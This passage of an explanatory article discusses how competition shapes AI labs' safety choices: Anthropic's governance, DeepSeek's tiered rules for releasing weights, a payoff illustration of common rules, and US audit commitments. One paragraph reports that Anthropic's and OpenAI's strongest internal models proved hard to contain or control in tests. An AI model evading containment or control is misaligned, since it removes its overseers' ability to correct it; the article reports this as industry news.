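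The two positions are partly compatible. Anthropic has not promised to keep slowing down while others speed up, and a six-week delay is short. It may also have been more cautious in a legal document for investors than it was after the sale. Still, anyone who predicted its behaviour from the filing would have expected no delay.

Anthropic's unusual structure limits the risk that, after the listing, shareholders who want higher profits will press it to cut its safety budget. In the cover pages of its November amendment, Anthropic says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the directors. The founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, except the election of the directors that the trust chooses.

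Ordinary shareholders in Anthropic therefore can't vote the managers out for spending too much on safety. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money later. The structure also gives the founders a lot of freedom to spend less. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as serving good governance more than AI safety.

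### Fear of the labs' own models

The strongest pressure for delay in late 2026 came from inside the labs. On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

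OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI had also paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

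The employees in the November account are anonymous and represent an unknown share of the staff. If the account is right, though, the labs are holding back models that would restore a long lead over the open-weight developers. They give up more by doing so as open models get closer to the ones they sell. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A lab that kept its new models internal could continue to race on research while the public models that outsiders can test and compare seemed to stand still.

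### DeepSeek's rules for its own weights

DeepSeek, like closed labs, now has rules that depend on rivals. On 3 December 2026, it published a summary of its policy for managing severe risks, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists as cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. The policy could keep DeepSeek's strongest future models from being downloaded.

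DeepSeek compares each new model with two others, the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed one, and places it in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
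| L3 | at or above the closed frontier | committee approval, and proof that the remaining risk is well below a fixed limit |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each kind of risk, regardless of a model's overall ranking, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. A model that is mediocre at most things but outstanding at hacking would fall into L3 for hacking. Because the weights are a single file, DeepSeek would then have to hold back the whole model unless it could remove the ability. DeepSeek also tests models planned for open release with its server-side safeguards switched off, since people who download the weights won't have them.

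The tiers shift when other developers publish models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed one scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 70, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is just as dangerous as before. OpenAI's third condition follows the same logic. Two open-weight developers with such rules could each make the other's next release easier. The fixed limit on risk prevents this only if DeepSeek also applies it strictly in the lower tiers.

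For closed labs, the policy matters most if DeepSeek catches up with them. DeepSeek assesses the release of weights separately from the release of a model through its own service, so it could then withhold the weights and sell only the service. Closed labs would still face a cheap competitor, but outside hosts couldn't push the price down towards the cost of hardware. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the restrictions as conditions on future releases.

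The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. 刘 points out that it is not yet clear whether companies will enforce their own promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

### How common rules would change the incentive

All these clauses respond to the same worry, that a lab that takes more care than its rivals will lose business to them. A rule that applied to every lab would remove much of that penalty. Suppose an extra month of testing would save a lab $40 million in expected accidents. If only one of two labs tests, it loses $100 million in sales and the other gains $60 million. If both test, each loses only $20 million, because customers have nowhere else to go. With these invented figures, each lab's result is:

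| | The other lab tests | The other lab doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | +$20 million | −$60 million |
| It doesn't test | +$60 million | nothing |

Each lab does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so neither tests and neither gains anything. A rule requiring both to test would leave each $20 million better off. This is one reason a lab might ask for regulation that would also apply to itself.

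An open-weight developer that the rule doesn't cover makes this harder. If customers can turn to a free model while both closed labs are testing, each lab might lose $50 million in sales instead of $20 million. Complying would then leave each lab $10 million worse off than if neither had tested, so both would have a reason to oppose the rule. The rule could still be worthwhile for everyone else, because the accidents would harm them too.

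The United States has begun to set common minimum rules. On 3 December, Reuters reported a White House statement that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement a voluntary agreement that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

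Auditors add roughly the same kind of cost for all six companies, so none of them gains much by refusing. They could also help customers tell careful labs from careless ones, though how much depends on what the auditors may inspect and publish. A company can hire an auditor and still test a model for only a few days, unless the standards specify how much testing it needs.

The agreement includes closed labs as well as Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights. But it doesn't include Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model, or any Chinese developer. The labs have not always welcomed such rules. A New York legislator quoted by Axios accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

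Amodei wants to go further, with a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and blocks models above certain levels of ability until they have safeguards to match. He also argues that competition can improve safety without any law. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down became interested in that practice after the recruits told them why. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

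His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he obviously stands to gain if people believe him. The mechanism is still plausible, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But it works only partly against an open-weight rival. A free model can draw away a closed lab's customers even if its developer hires none of the lab's staff, so a lab known for caring about safety may keep its researchers and still lose the sales that pay for their work.
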